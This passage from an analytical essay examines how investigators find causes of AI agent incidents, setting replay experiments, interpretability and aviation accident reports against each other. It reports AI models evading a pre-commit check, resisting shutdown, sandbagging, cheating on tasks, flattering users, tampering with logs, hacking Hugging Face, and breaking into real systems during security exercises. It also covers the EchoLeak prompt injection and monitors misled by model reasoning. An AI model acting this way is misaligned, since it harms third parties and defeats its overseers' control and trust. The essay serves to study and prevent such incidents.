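Vetter and colleagues also found that the rise in a feature's activity during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly steering with it affected misalignment. Anthropic similarly found no clear correlation in Mythos Preview between a feature's causal effect and the change in its activity over later training. An investigator with only the activity readings could not have picked out the features that influenced the model's behavior.

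Wang and colleagues also had unusually favourable conditions, as they acknowledge. They already knew about the behaviour, could reproduce and grade it easily, and had copies of the model from before and after a short round of training. Someone investigating the deleted logging module might have none of these advantages.

### What a label adds

In 2024 the research lab Transluce examined why Llama 3.1 8B tended to say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Its software attached written labels to the active neurons, and some labels referred to the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers switched off neurons related to Bible verses, the model was more likely to answer correctly.

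This is good evidence that the neurons contributed to the mistake, but much weaker evidence that Bible verses did. Dates, section numbers and software versions also put 9.11 after 9.8. A neuron that responds to all such numbering might respond most strongly to Bible verses merely because the sample of text contained many of them. Someone could test this by asking the model to compare 312.11 with 312.8. No book of the Bible has 312 chapters, so if the model relies on verses specifically, it should make the mistake less often.

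Labels help researchers decide what to test. Vetter and colleagues chose features whose labels suggested traits such as manipulation or sarcasm, then compared them with random features whose activity had also changed during fine-tuning. In three models, the chosen features produced misaligned answers at average rates of 2.2 to 4.6 percent, compared with 0.2 percent or less for the random ones, but only 20 percent of the chosen features induced any misalignment.

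A feature's label can also suggest more wrongdoing than the evidence supports. Anthropic found a feature in Opus 4.5 that was most active on descriptions of scams, and labelled it "fraud/deception". The feature was also active when a user asked the model to play a human character in a harmless exercise. Anthropic could not rule out that the model represents such role-play as deceptive, but the feature may equally respond to any assumed identity. Writing "a deception feature was active" in an incident report would suggest that the model was trying to deceive someone, which the activation alone does not show.

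The investigators of the deleted module can check their "surveillance" label by editing the code base. In one test, they could describe the module as a performance cache without changing what it does. In another, they could give a real cache the name and comments of a monitor. If the pattern appears only when a module is described as a monitor, the label is probably about right. If it appears for both modules however they are described, it may represent only "module that slows the tests".

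## Causes named in investigations of misbehaving models

Investigators of misbehaving models have named causes including ambiguous instructions, misread situations, training signals and configuration errors. They have mostly relied on experiments that change the text or files a model receives and leave its internals alone. For example, if an agent that deleted a module leaves it in place once the comments call it a performance cache, the original description contributed to the deletion. Investigators can learn this without examining the model's activations.

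### Testing rival explanations

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model took a concerning action. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, advised by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, practised it on openly available models, and the paper *Model Incrimination* applies it in six artificial environments. The right repair depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough for a confused agent, but an agent that meant to escape oversight would look for a way round the filter.

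An investigation goes roughly like this:

1. Read the transcripts, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), and list the explanations that would fit.
2. Work out what each explanation predicts about a changed prompt or environment.
3. Make the change, run the model many times and compare how often it takes the action.
4. Look for agreement between experiments that are unlikely to share the same flaw.

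Investigators have to rely on agreement to judge explanations, because nobody has an independent record of why a model acted. The chain of thought provides possible explanations but can't settle which is right, since a model's stated reasons may be incomplete or wrong.

These experiments are simple to run but easy to get wrong. If investigators delete the comment explaining that the logging module reports to a reviewer but leave the file named "audit log", the agent can still tell what it is. If they instead swap in a smaller module, the tests may also run faster, so two things have changed. Removing one line of the prompt at a time can miss causes that substitute for each other, just as ablating one component at a time can.

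### Kimi and the blocked commit

Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, had to improve type checking in a software library. It was told to install a program that checks the code before each commit (a saved set of changes), then add and commit a marker file. The library already had many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix the errors or violate the prompt by evading the check. It evaded the check in 13 percent of runs.

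Kimi's reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. That suggests laziness, but Kimi might also have mistakenly thought it wasn't supposed to fix them.

The researchers varied the number of errors and found that Kimi evaded the check steadily less often as there was less to fix. This is what we would expect if Kimi was avoiding effort, but a model could also reasonably decide that repairing a whole library goes beyond a small request. The researchers therefore described the situation to Kimi in the third person and asked what should be done. If Kimi had been confused about the task, it should sometimes have answered that the errors should stay, but it never did. Together, the two results are good evidence that Kimi evaded the check out of laziness.

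Whether this was misalignment depends on whether Kimi knew the developer would disapprove. The researchers reasoned that if Kimi knew, it would try to hide the workaround, so they let it choose whether a later review would be narrow or broad. Only the broad review would catch the workaround. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after evading the check than after fixing all the errors.

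They treat this as an absence of evidence rather than proof of innocence. Kimi might have recognised the test or found the choice of reviews confusing. It might also have known it was breaking the rules but been unwilling to cover this up. The last possibility seems to me the most serious, because the test measures concealment while the definition of misalignment concerns knowledge. Kimi sometimes justified itself by reasoning that its approach was more proper than the user's, which suggests it at least knew the two differed.

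Small samples add to the problem. Suppose the researchers had run 100 sessions and Kimi had evaded the check in 13. If it concealed its work in a fifth of such cases, the chance of seeing no concealment in those 13 would be about one in 18 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). An ATSB investigator would still record the absence of concealment in the evidence table.

### When clearer instructions remove the behaviour

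Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that the researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism even when their instructions told them not to, which looks like self-preservation.

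Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. One instruction was to complete the problems and another was to allow shutdown, but it was unclear which had priority. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction came first, the resistance disappeared.

By the earlier formula, if a change cuts the rate to zero, every instance depended on whatever the change removed, so the ambiguity was a but-for cause. The models' priorities were also a cause, because a model that always put shutdown first would not have needed the clarification. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. An investigator comparing prompts would therefore blame the ambiguity, while one comparing models under the same prompt would blame something about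 the models that resisted. Mackie's causal field matters here because rewriting the prompt fixes only the ambiguity.

The result does count against a strong drive for self-preservation, which should not vanish when somebody rewords a sentence. A weak one might.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases of alarming behaviour with benign explanations, most of which concern the prompt or how the model interpreted its situation. For example, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading documentation that a high score would have consequences for its deployment. It often interpreted the documentation as an instruction to underperform. The cases were chosen to show that alarming behaviour can be benign, so they can't be used to estimate how often it is.

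Some of the exonerations are also weaker than others. In another environment, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt to help an older model solve maths problems, and it often copied in the answers to the practice set. It stopped when the software made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post concludes that the copying was poor judgement, but a model that knew it was cheating might also have stopped under the same requirement.

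### Several causes at once

Singh and Kroiz also studied a case that had no single explanation. Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. In the company's files, it found a legal review showing that the main client used the company's product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added warnings about this to the email in 65 percent of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, it never added a warning.

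They then removed possible reasons for the warnings. Removing the ethically troubling content had the largest single effect, reducing the warning rate from 65 to 35 percent. At least 30 of every 65 warnings, or 46 percent, therefore depended on it, so ethical concern may not meet the ATSB's 66 percent standard. Removing several reasons together reduced the rate to about 3 percent, so at least 95 percent of the warnings depended on the group. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference until the researchers had removed some of the stronger reasons, and backup attention heads behave similarly.

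The warning rate also depended on the recipient. Kimi included warnings in 88 percent of emails to the company's board, 29 percent to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. If ethical concerns alone explained the warnings, Kimi should have warned a regulator at least as often as the board, so Singh and Kroiz infer that the recipient's financial stake mattered too.

Kimi's own explanations did little to help identify the causes. It endorsed many motives at once and cited some other motives more often than the ethical concerns, even though removing those concerns had the largest effect. An incident report based on its reasoning would probably have ranked the causes wrongly. Singh and Kroiz used no evidence from the models' internals in any of their investigations, even though they chose open models partly because these allow a wider range of methods.

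### Companies' own accounts

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's evaluations and user trials had looked good before release, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The following month, OpenAI said it believed that several changes to training had together weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check. One of them was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI based this explanation mainly on a review of what had changed, and did not refer to the model's internal mechanisms.

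xAI twice traced misbehaviour by its chatbot Grok to the instructions that the bot received. In May 2025, Grok kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X, and xAI announced that somebody had changed the bot's system prompt (its standing instructions) without authorisation. In July, after Grok had praised Hitler, xAI blamed an update to the surrounding software that had brought back old instructions. It had run ablations to find the lines responsible, which included one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. These were ablations of sentences, not of attention heads, and they gave xAI something it could delete the same day.

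xAI described the July cause as independent of the underlying language model. That is true of the software update, but another model might not have responded to the same lines by praising Hitler.

OpenAI had a much larger incident in July 2026, when its agents hacked Hugging Face over several days, coordinating through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* draws lessons about security, such as making controls independent of one another, and about alignment. It describes reward hacking (getting a high score by means the designers did not intend) as a common problem in training and evaluations, and persistence as a valuable trait that can amplify misalignment. Both are general tendencies that an investigator can observe across many transcripts without examining the model's internals.

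Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder events, some of them on US government websites. It groups them by what Claude did:

- ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get round limits in its own browsing tool

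Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact, briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Without this information, outsiders have a harder time testing any explanation.

The choice of words implies a view about cause. Anthropic called the actions "unintended," while Moon (2026) described the same events as attempts in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

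Two accounts of the same behaviour can name different causes and both be right. Researchers traced most of the simulated blackmail to an instruction in the prompt. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the origin of the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil.

### Four break-ins and a revised explanation

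Internal evidence had a clearer role in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's machine. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

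Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause and believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. NASA would probably place the error earlier in the causal chain, because the model's own actions came between it and the harm. The error passes the but-for test under either classification, and nobody needed to examine a model to establish that.

It was harder to explain why the models went ahead. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was that Claude kept writing this in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

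In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where most people get Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the session in isolation, they judged 79 percent of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only 1 percent of its actions.

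Anthropic then edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. In its simple form, the July explanation therefore fails a but-for test, because doubts about the simulation did not make the model stop. But when a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

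None of the original prompts specified which systems were in scope. This omission looks like an obvious contributing factor, but stating the scope at the start of a session of nearly 1,900 actions might have had very little effect. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays, and without a reminder it stopped in none. With three turns between the reminder and the action, it stopped in 40 percent.

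Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its name was almost the same as the fictional company's. Anthropic edited this transcript too. The last column shows the earlier formula applied to the results.

| Change to the transcript | Replays with any action against the real site | Minimum share of those actions that the change would have prevented |
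|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | – |
| Registration record showing an established business | 67% | 3% |
| Banner on the site forbidding access | 23% | 67% |
| Note to the model forbidding access | 0% | 100% |

The banner's effect only just meets the ATSB's standard. The published percentages are consistent with about 48 replays of each version, so sampling error could easily put the effect below that standard. The banner had a larger effect on serious actions, such as changing data or bypassing a login, which fell by 90 percent, from 20.8 to 2.1 percent of replays.

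Anthropic concludes that the attack seemed to depend on a belief that it was authorised. The replays support a slightly different claim, that a clear prohibition would probably have stopped the attack. Opus 4.7 raised ownership or authorisation in only 1.5 percent of replays, so it may have had no view on either until somebody asked.

### What the activations added

Anthropic also examined activations from two of the incidents. It used natural-language autoencoders and a tool called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In the Mythos 5 session, the model described the environment as simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these, or 19 percent, the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The template lens found signs of uncertainty slightly more often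 in sentences that called the environment simulated (11.6 percent of tokens) than in comparable sentences (8.2 percent).

The 19 percent would be more informative if compared with the rate for sessions that really were simulated, since these autoencoders can invent details. Anthropic considers the internal results inconclusive on their own and thinks they only weakly suggest that the model had doubts it did not express. It also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to follow-up questions and found them in 4 percent. It notes that these signs could be innocent, because a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe what the answer says.

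A firm finding of hidden doubt would have helped to classify the upload as misalignment instead of a mistake, but it would not have explained why the model did it. The replays had shown that openly expressed doubt didn't stop the model, so there is little reason to think that hidden doubt determined what it did. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, based mainly on transcripts, questions and replays. It could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

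Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the model's follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about replays and tools that examine the model's internals. An interpretability researcher might instead rank activations first, since they don't depend on the model's honesty. Anthropic's ranking seems to put too much trust in the chain of thought, given that relying on it produced the July explanation.

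### What investigators need to preserve

All of this work depends on recreating the incident. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends that companies keep at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system. To replay the deletion of the logging module, investigators need the files as they were just before it, including any changes the agent had made earlier in the session.

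Companies may need to keep these records for a long time. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the model also had internet access. It did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for others.

The agent must also be unable to alter the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days spent at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face incident. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes agents trying to tamper with logs as part of an effort to trick the program that scored them. The incident involved about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, so one agent's transcript would not be enough for a replay. Investigators would also need the message board as each agent saw it.

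Replay results also depend on the exact version of the model. Anthropic used nine different models to replay the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of replays, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back every time. A developer that had kept only its newest model could have concluded that the incident was a fluke. One of the four incidents involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version from partway through development that a company might have no other reason to keep.

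Responses from outside services are the hardest part to reproduce. A website may have changed since the incident, and investigators should not attack a real company again to reproduce a model's attack on it. Anthropic had another Claude model invent the responses, but the model under investigation may notice. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 scenario, the model correctly regarded the situation as fake in some way in every run where it took severely harmful actions. Recorded responses avoid this problem only until the model does something it didn't do in the original session.

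With these materials, investigators can find out whether the original outcome was typical. In one incident, an internal research model recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so someone who read only the original transcript might overestimate the model's judgement. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If the chances were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

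### If the reasoning becomes unreadable

The main objection to model forensics is that it relies on reasoning people can read. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives an argument, which it attributes largely to Rohin Shah, that even if a monitor could answer every yes-or-no question correctly from a model's chain of thought, somebody would still have to think of the right question. Few investigators would have thought to ask whether Claude Opus 4.5 had taken its search results for planted text. If future models reason in a form that people cannot read, investigators will need another source of ideas.

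Readable reasoning can also mislead. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, apparently because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

Some of the alternatives already exist. Investigators can resample a session from many points to find where the outcome changed, which requires no theory about motives. They can automatically test many edits to the prompt, as CHIVE does. They can also interrupt the model and question it, although its answers depend on how the question is worded. For example, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers normally and 27 percent when told its answer was a private note.

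Interpretability tools could also suggest explanations, and this may turn out to be their most useful role in an investigation. Asking a language model is currently a strong alternative, since older Claude models could often guess the published cause from a description of the behaviour alone. It would probably work less well for a cause as strange to people as the one in the Opus 4.5 case.

Any explanation based on activations would still need a test that other people could follow. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to convince a broad audience. If the coding agent had written no reasoning, the surveillance pattern might have given investigators the idea of relabelling the module. A regulator could then ignore the pattern and compare how often the agent deleted the module under each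 label.

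## From the internal mechanism back to training, deployment and organisation

Suppose the investigation of the deleted logging module goes as well as anyone could hope. Two teams agree on a circuit, they chose the replacement value in advance, and ablating the circuit cuts deletions from 30 in 100 replays to 2. A regulator could accept all of this and still refuse to record the circuit as a root cause, because a circuit may be the wrong kind of thing. The objection has three premises:

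1. A circuit shows how a model produces a behaviour, not what led to it.
2. A root cause has to come before the event and lead to it.
3. People have to be able to correct a root cause, and finding a circuit doesn't give them a way to do so.

Most agencies' definitions support the requirement that a root cause lead to the event. The claims about circuits are easier to dispute.

### Explaining an event and explaining a tendency

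The objection relies on a distinction that the philosopher Wesley Salmon drew in 1984 and that Carl Craver, among others, has since developed. An etiological explanation gives the history that led to something, and a constitutive explanation describes its parts and how they work together. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, use the kidney as an example. An etiological explanation of why kidneys regulate the concentration of the blood describes how kidneys develop and how natural selection shaped them, while a constitutive one describes what the parts of a kidney do at this moment.

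Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the investigator wants to explain, though it seems to succeed because a circuit looks constitutive. In another of Siegel and Craver's examples, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The hair dryer, together with the law that gases expand when heated, explains the pop. But explaining why gases expand when heated requires describing their molecules, since the law only restates that they do.

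"Why did the agent delete this module?" is like the question about the pop, while "Why does this model tend to delete modules that slow the tests?" is like the question about gases. Incident investigators mostly ask the first kind of question, and they can often answer it without describing a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the example of smoking, which explains a case of lung cancer even if nobody describes how smoke damages a cell. Likewise, if the agent usually deletes slow modules that nothing calls, and this was such a module, we have an etiological explanation of the deletion. Researchers can establish this by varying only the prompt and the files.

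However, the steps inside a model can also be part of an event's history. Philosophers sometimes describe a mechanism as a process that runs from an input to an output, with its components as the causal steps in between. A language model fits this description. It computes the activations in its middle layers before it computes the scores for the next token, so in a single run the surveillance pattern came milliseconds before the delete command. If suppressing the pattern prevents the command, the pattern led to it. The premise that a circuit can't show what led to a behaviour is therefore false for a circuit traced in one session.

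The objection to calling a circuit a cause holds up better when the circuit describes what the model does in general. The model's tendency to delete monitors consists of the circuit's operation, just as a gas's temperature consists of the motion of its molecules, so the circuit doesn't cause the tendency. Siegel and Craver note that philosophers have general reasons to doubt that parts interact causally with the wholes that contain them. An incident report stating that "circuit C caused the model's tendency to remove oversight" would therefore not explain where the tendency came from, even though it would appear to.

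A report without a mechanism can make the opposite mistake of redescribing the behaviour instead of explaining it. Siegel and Craver recall the old joke that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only redescribes what the pill does. "The model disabled its monitor because it is misaligned" can explain just as little if the only evidence of misalignment is that it disabled the monitor. If the report identifies a circuit, investigators have something to check besides the behaviour.

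### A causal chain with two ends

Interpretability researchers reply to the objection by denying the contrast it draws between explaining why and explaining how. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts the slogan "explaining why by explaining how" and defines the field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, and a causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process step by step from cause to effect, without gaps.

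They also call an explanation faithful only if it matches the network's output and its intermediate steps match the activations at each layer. The XOR networks with thousands of perfect explanations show how hard it is to find only one that meets this standard, but it is the right standard for claiming a cause. An explanation that predicts the delete command through steps other than the model's would not describe how this deletion happened.

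So mechanistic explanations are causal, but they cover only part of the causal chain behind an incident. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes a stricter definition that some researchers prefer, under which a mechanistic explanation is a complete causal pathway from a model's inputs to its outputs. Even an explanation that meets this standard starts at the prompt and stops at a set of probabilities for the next token. It leaves out the person who wrote the prompt, the training that produced the weights, and the software that ran the model's command and deleted the file.

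Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this. They distinguish a language model from the system around it, which includes token sampling, tools and any other models, and write that "only systems behave". They expect explanations of the model to be insufficient when the system is complicated, and they single out groups of interacting agents, which can have properties that studying one agent would not reveal. They regard the field's focus on models as a historical accident and would welcome a new field that explained systems.

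### A defect in the weights

Someone defending circuits as root causes can point out that the model's weights existed long before the session began. If a lasting defect in them made the deletion likely, that defect was a prior condition, just as corrosion in a pipe exists before the leak. NASA defines a condition as any "as-found state", whether or not an event produced it, that may affect safety, and the weights of a released model clearly fit that definition.

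This reply answers the complaint that a circuit comes too late to be a root cause, but it doesn't establish that the circuit is a defect. An inspector can call a crack a defect because the part no longer matches its drawing, but, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, nobody draws up a blueprint for how a neural network should do its task. The investigators need some other comparison, such as an earlier version of the model that leaves monitors alone. Without one, they may call the circuit defective and then find that the model uses it to clear out dead code in thousands of useful sessions. The problem would then be the combination of an ordinary circuit and an unusual module.

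A circuit in a model's weights also has earlier causes. NASA's sample analysis concerns equipment damaged by liquid nitrogen from a leaking pipe. The pipe leaked because a defective seal failed, and the analyst traces the causes further back. One branch leads to an inspection that nobody performed because there were too few inspectors. Another leads to the lack of a maintenance procedure, for which nobody had set aside money. The circuit is like the seal. It existed before the harm, it led to the harm, and somebody should fix it, but it is an intermediate cause in NASA's terms because an analyst can still ask how it got there.

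An investigator who follows the US Department of Energy's definition of a root cause could stop at the model's weights if correcting them prevented a recurrence, without tracing the incident back to a budget.

### Three accidents with a technical mechanism

Accident investigators have long had to decide what to do after finding a mechanism. An airliner crash, the loss of a space shuttle and a car crash show that this decision depends little on how strong the technical evidence is.

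On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427 rolled left and dived into the ground near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427* gives the probable cause as a loss of control after the Boeing 737's rudder swung to its blowdown limit, the furthest angle it can hold against the airflow. The rudder "most likely" moved opposite to the pilots' command because one of two sliding parts in a hydraulic valve had jammed and the other had travelled too far.

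The flight recorder didn't show this, because it hadn't stored the rudder's position and had stored the aircraft's heading only once a second. The NTSB therefore assumed a set of control movements, simulated the flight, compared the result with the recorded flight, and adjusted the movements until the two matched. Investigators tried jams at 22, 50, 71 and 100 percent of the slide's travel from neutral, and the jam at 100 percent fitted the heading data best. They could match the flight with a pilot pressing the pedal with 400 pounds of force, falling to 200, but also with about 70 pounds throughout.

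Boeing's rival explanation was that the first officer pushed the left pedal and held it down until impact. Its method required investigators to fill in the aircraft's heading between the recorded points, and many different curves fitted those points. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when several circuits reproduce one behaviour. A better fit to the same data would probably not have settled the dispute.

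The NTSB also drew on studies of human performance, from which it concluded that the crew had not held full left rudder for more than 20 seconds. It examined two other 737s, including Eastwind flight 517, on which the captain had commanded left rudder and the rudder had gone right. The NTSB conceded that the valve could jam without leaving obvious physical evidence. According to AVweb's *USAir 427*, Boeing argued that a theory needed "conclusive" and "decisive" support before the NTSB could call it a probable cause, while the pilots' union maintained that some jams leave no marks. The NTSB still named the jam, but kept the words "most likely".

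The NTSB's probable cause mentions no organisation, but its findings and recommendations do. It criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for being slow to require better recorders, a delay that had hampered the search for the cause. It expected the redesigned rudder system to prevent this particular reversal, but warned that other failures could still make a pilot lose control. It therefore asked the FAA to require a rudder system with reliable redundancy and better training for pilots. Flight International reported that US airlines' 737s had new valves by the time the NTSB revised its verdict on an earlier 737 crash at Colorado Springs.

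The evidence was much stronger for the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing from inside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) states this physical cause without qualifying it as probable.

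Several independent lines of evidence supported the foam explanation. According to the findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now, data from an onboard recorder placed the breach on the wing's leading edge, and the recovered debris narrowed it to one panel. Separate tests showed that foam could cause a wide range of damage on impact. Alone, these tests would have shown only what the mechanism could do, as a steering experiment does. The recorder data and debris connected that mechanism to Columbia's last flight. Scott Hubbard, who oversaw the tests, summed up the result as "the foam did it" in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

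The board nevertheless gave NASA's history and culture as much weight as the foam, and described the foam as easier to understand and correct. Graham Warwick reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, named two causes, the breach and the loss of NASA's internal checks and balances. The 29 recommendations addressed both. Like the ATSB, the board kept a separate category for problems it had noticed that might have had nothing to do with the accident.

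The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the closest of the three to an AI incident. A test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB could see what the software had computed from the record it kept. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Once the software recognised the danger, it also delayed braking for a second, as it was designed to do to prevent needless emergency stops.

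Little in this account was open to dispute, but the NTSB did not include the changing classifications in its statement of probable cause. It gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

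Investigators therefore gave the most prominent place to the least certain of the three mechanisms, and the least prominent to the one they could read directly from the logs. One plausible reason is that the organisations differed in what they had expected to go wrong. Uber was testing unfinished software and had put a person in the car to catch its mistakes, whereas the 737 had no second rudder in case the first one reversed.

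The coding agent is like Uber's car in this respect. The company logged the agent's commands because it expected some of them to be bad. If a circuit produced a bad command, the findings should include it, but the more serious failure is that the agent had access to the safeguard.

All three investigations treated a mechanism as part of the explanation of the accident, which counts against the strict version of the objection. The cases also give reason not to stop at the mechanism. Even in its report on flight 427, which included the valve in the probable cause, the NTSB recommended changes to protect passengers from failures elsewhere in the rudder system.

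### System, context and cognitive error

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a scheme for sorting such factors, modelled partly on the one aviation investigators use for human error. System factors are the developer's choices that stay the same across uses, namely the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to each use and include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. They come closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors.

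In the case of the deleted module, the scheme would produce something like this:

| Category | Possible factor | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| System: training | Rewards for fast tests took no account of lost monitoring | Change the rewards |
| System: scaffolding | No check on commands that delete files | Hold such commands for approval |
| Context: tools | The agent could write to its own monitor | Remove the permission |
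| Context: information | No comment explained what the module was for | Document it |
| Cognitive: understanding | The agent took the module for dead code | Make monitors easier to recognise |
| Cognitive: decision | The agent recognised the monitor and deleted it | Retrain, and restrict the agent meanwhile |

A circuit doesn't fit neatly into any row. It isn't a contextual factor, because it is inside the model, or a cognitive error, because Ezell and colleagues define these as observable flaws in what an agent does and warn against inferring a human-like mind from them. The four kinds of system factor cover what developers did to the model and around it, not what the model learned as a result, although a lasting circuit resembles a system factor because the weights stay the same across uses. Ezell and colleagues call their list incomplete, so an investigator could add a category for learned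 mechanisms, between the training that produced a mechanism and the error that the mechanism produced.

The finding would be most useful for choosing between the last two rows of the table. Ezell and colleagues describe the same problem with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made the assistant leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Public information doesn't show which happened. The failure looks the same either way, but better labelling of untrusted text should help much more in the first case.

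Ezell and colleagues would look first at the model's reasoning traces, and they say a severe incident could justify access to the model itself. That order makes sense. If the agent wrote "this module sends my commands to a reviewer" before deleting the module, investigators don't need to identify a circuit to reject the idea that it saw only dead code. If it wrote nothing, internal evidence backed by an intervention might be the best available.

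They also advise analysts to put an ambiguous factor in whichever category best helps them find a repair. This is sensible for prevention, but it gives a company some freedom to choose a category that makes the repair look cheap. A developer could describe the missing comment as a contextual factor and blame the customer, or describe the agent's lack of knowledge about monitoring code as a gap in training and accept the blame.

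### Whether a mechanism tells engineers where to edit

The remaining premise, that finding a circuit gives nobody a way to correct it, contradicts what philosophers have usually thought. A mechanic who knows which valve jams, for example, knows which one to replace. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), mechanistic explanations, unlike general laws, reveal opportunities to manipulate and control a phenomenon.

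The best-known evidence against this in language models comes from research on editing facts. Researchers had tried to find where a model stores a fact by scrambling the subject of a sentence, then restoring one activation at a time to see which one brought back the right answer. The strongest effects often appeared in the MLPs of the middle layers, and engineers developed methods for rewriting the weights there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether those effects were a good reason to edit those layers. Hase and colleagues edited facts at various layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and compared the success of each edit with the effect of restoring activations at the same layer.

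Tracing results had almost no relationship to edit success. Edits often worked well at layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. Once the researchers knew which layer they were editing, the tracing result for a particular fact was almost no further help in predicting whether the edit would succeed.

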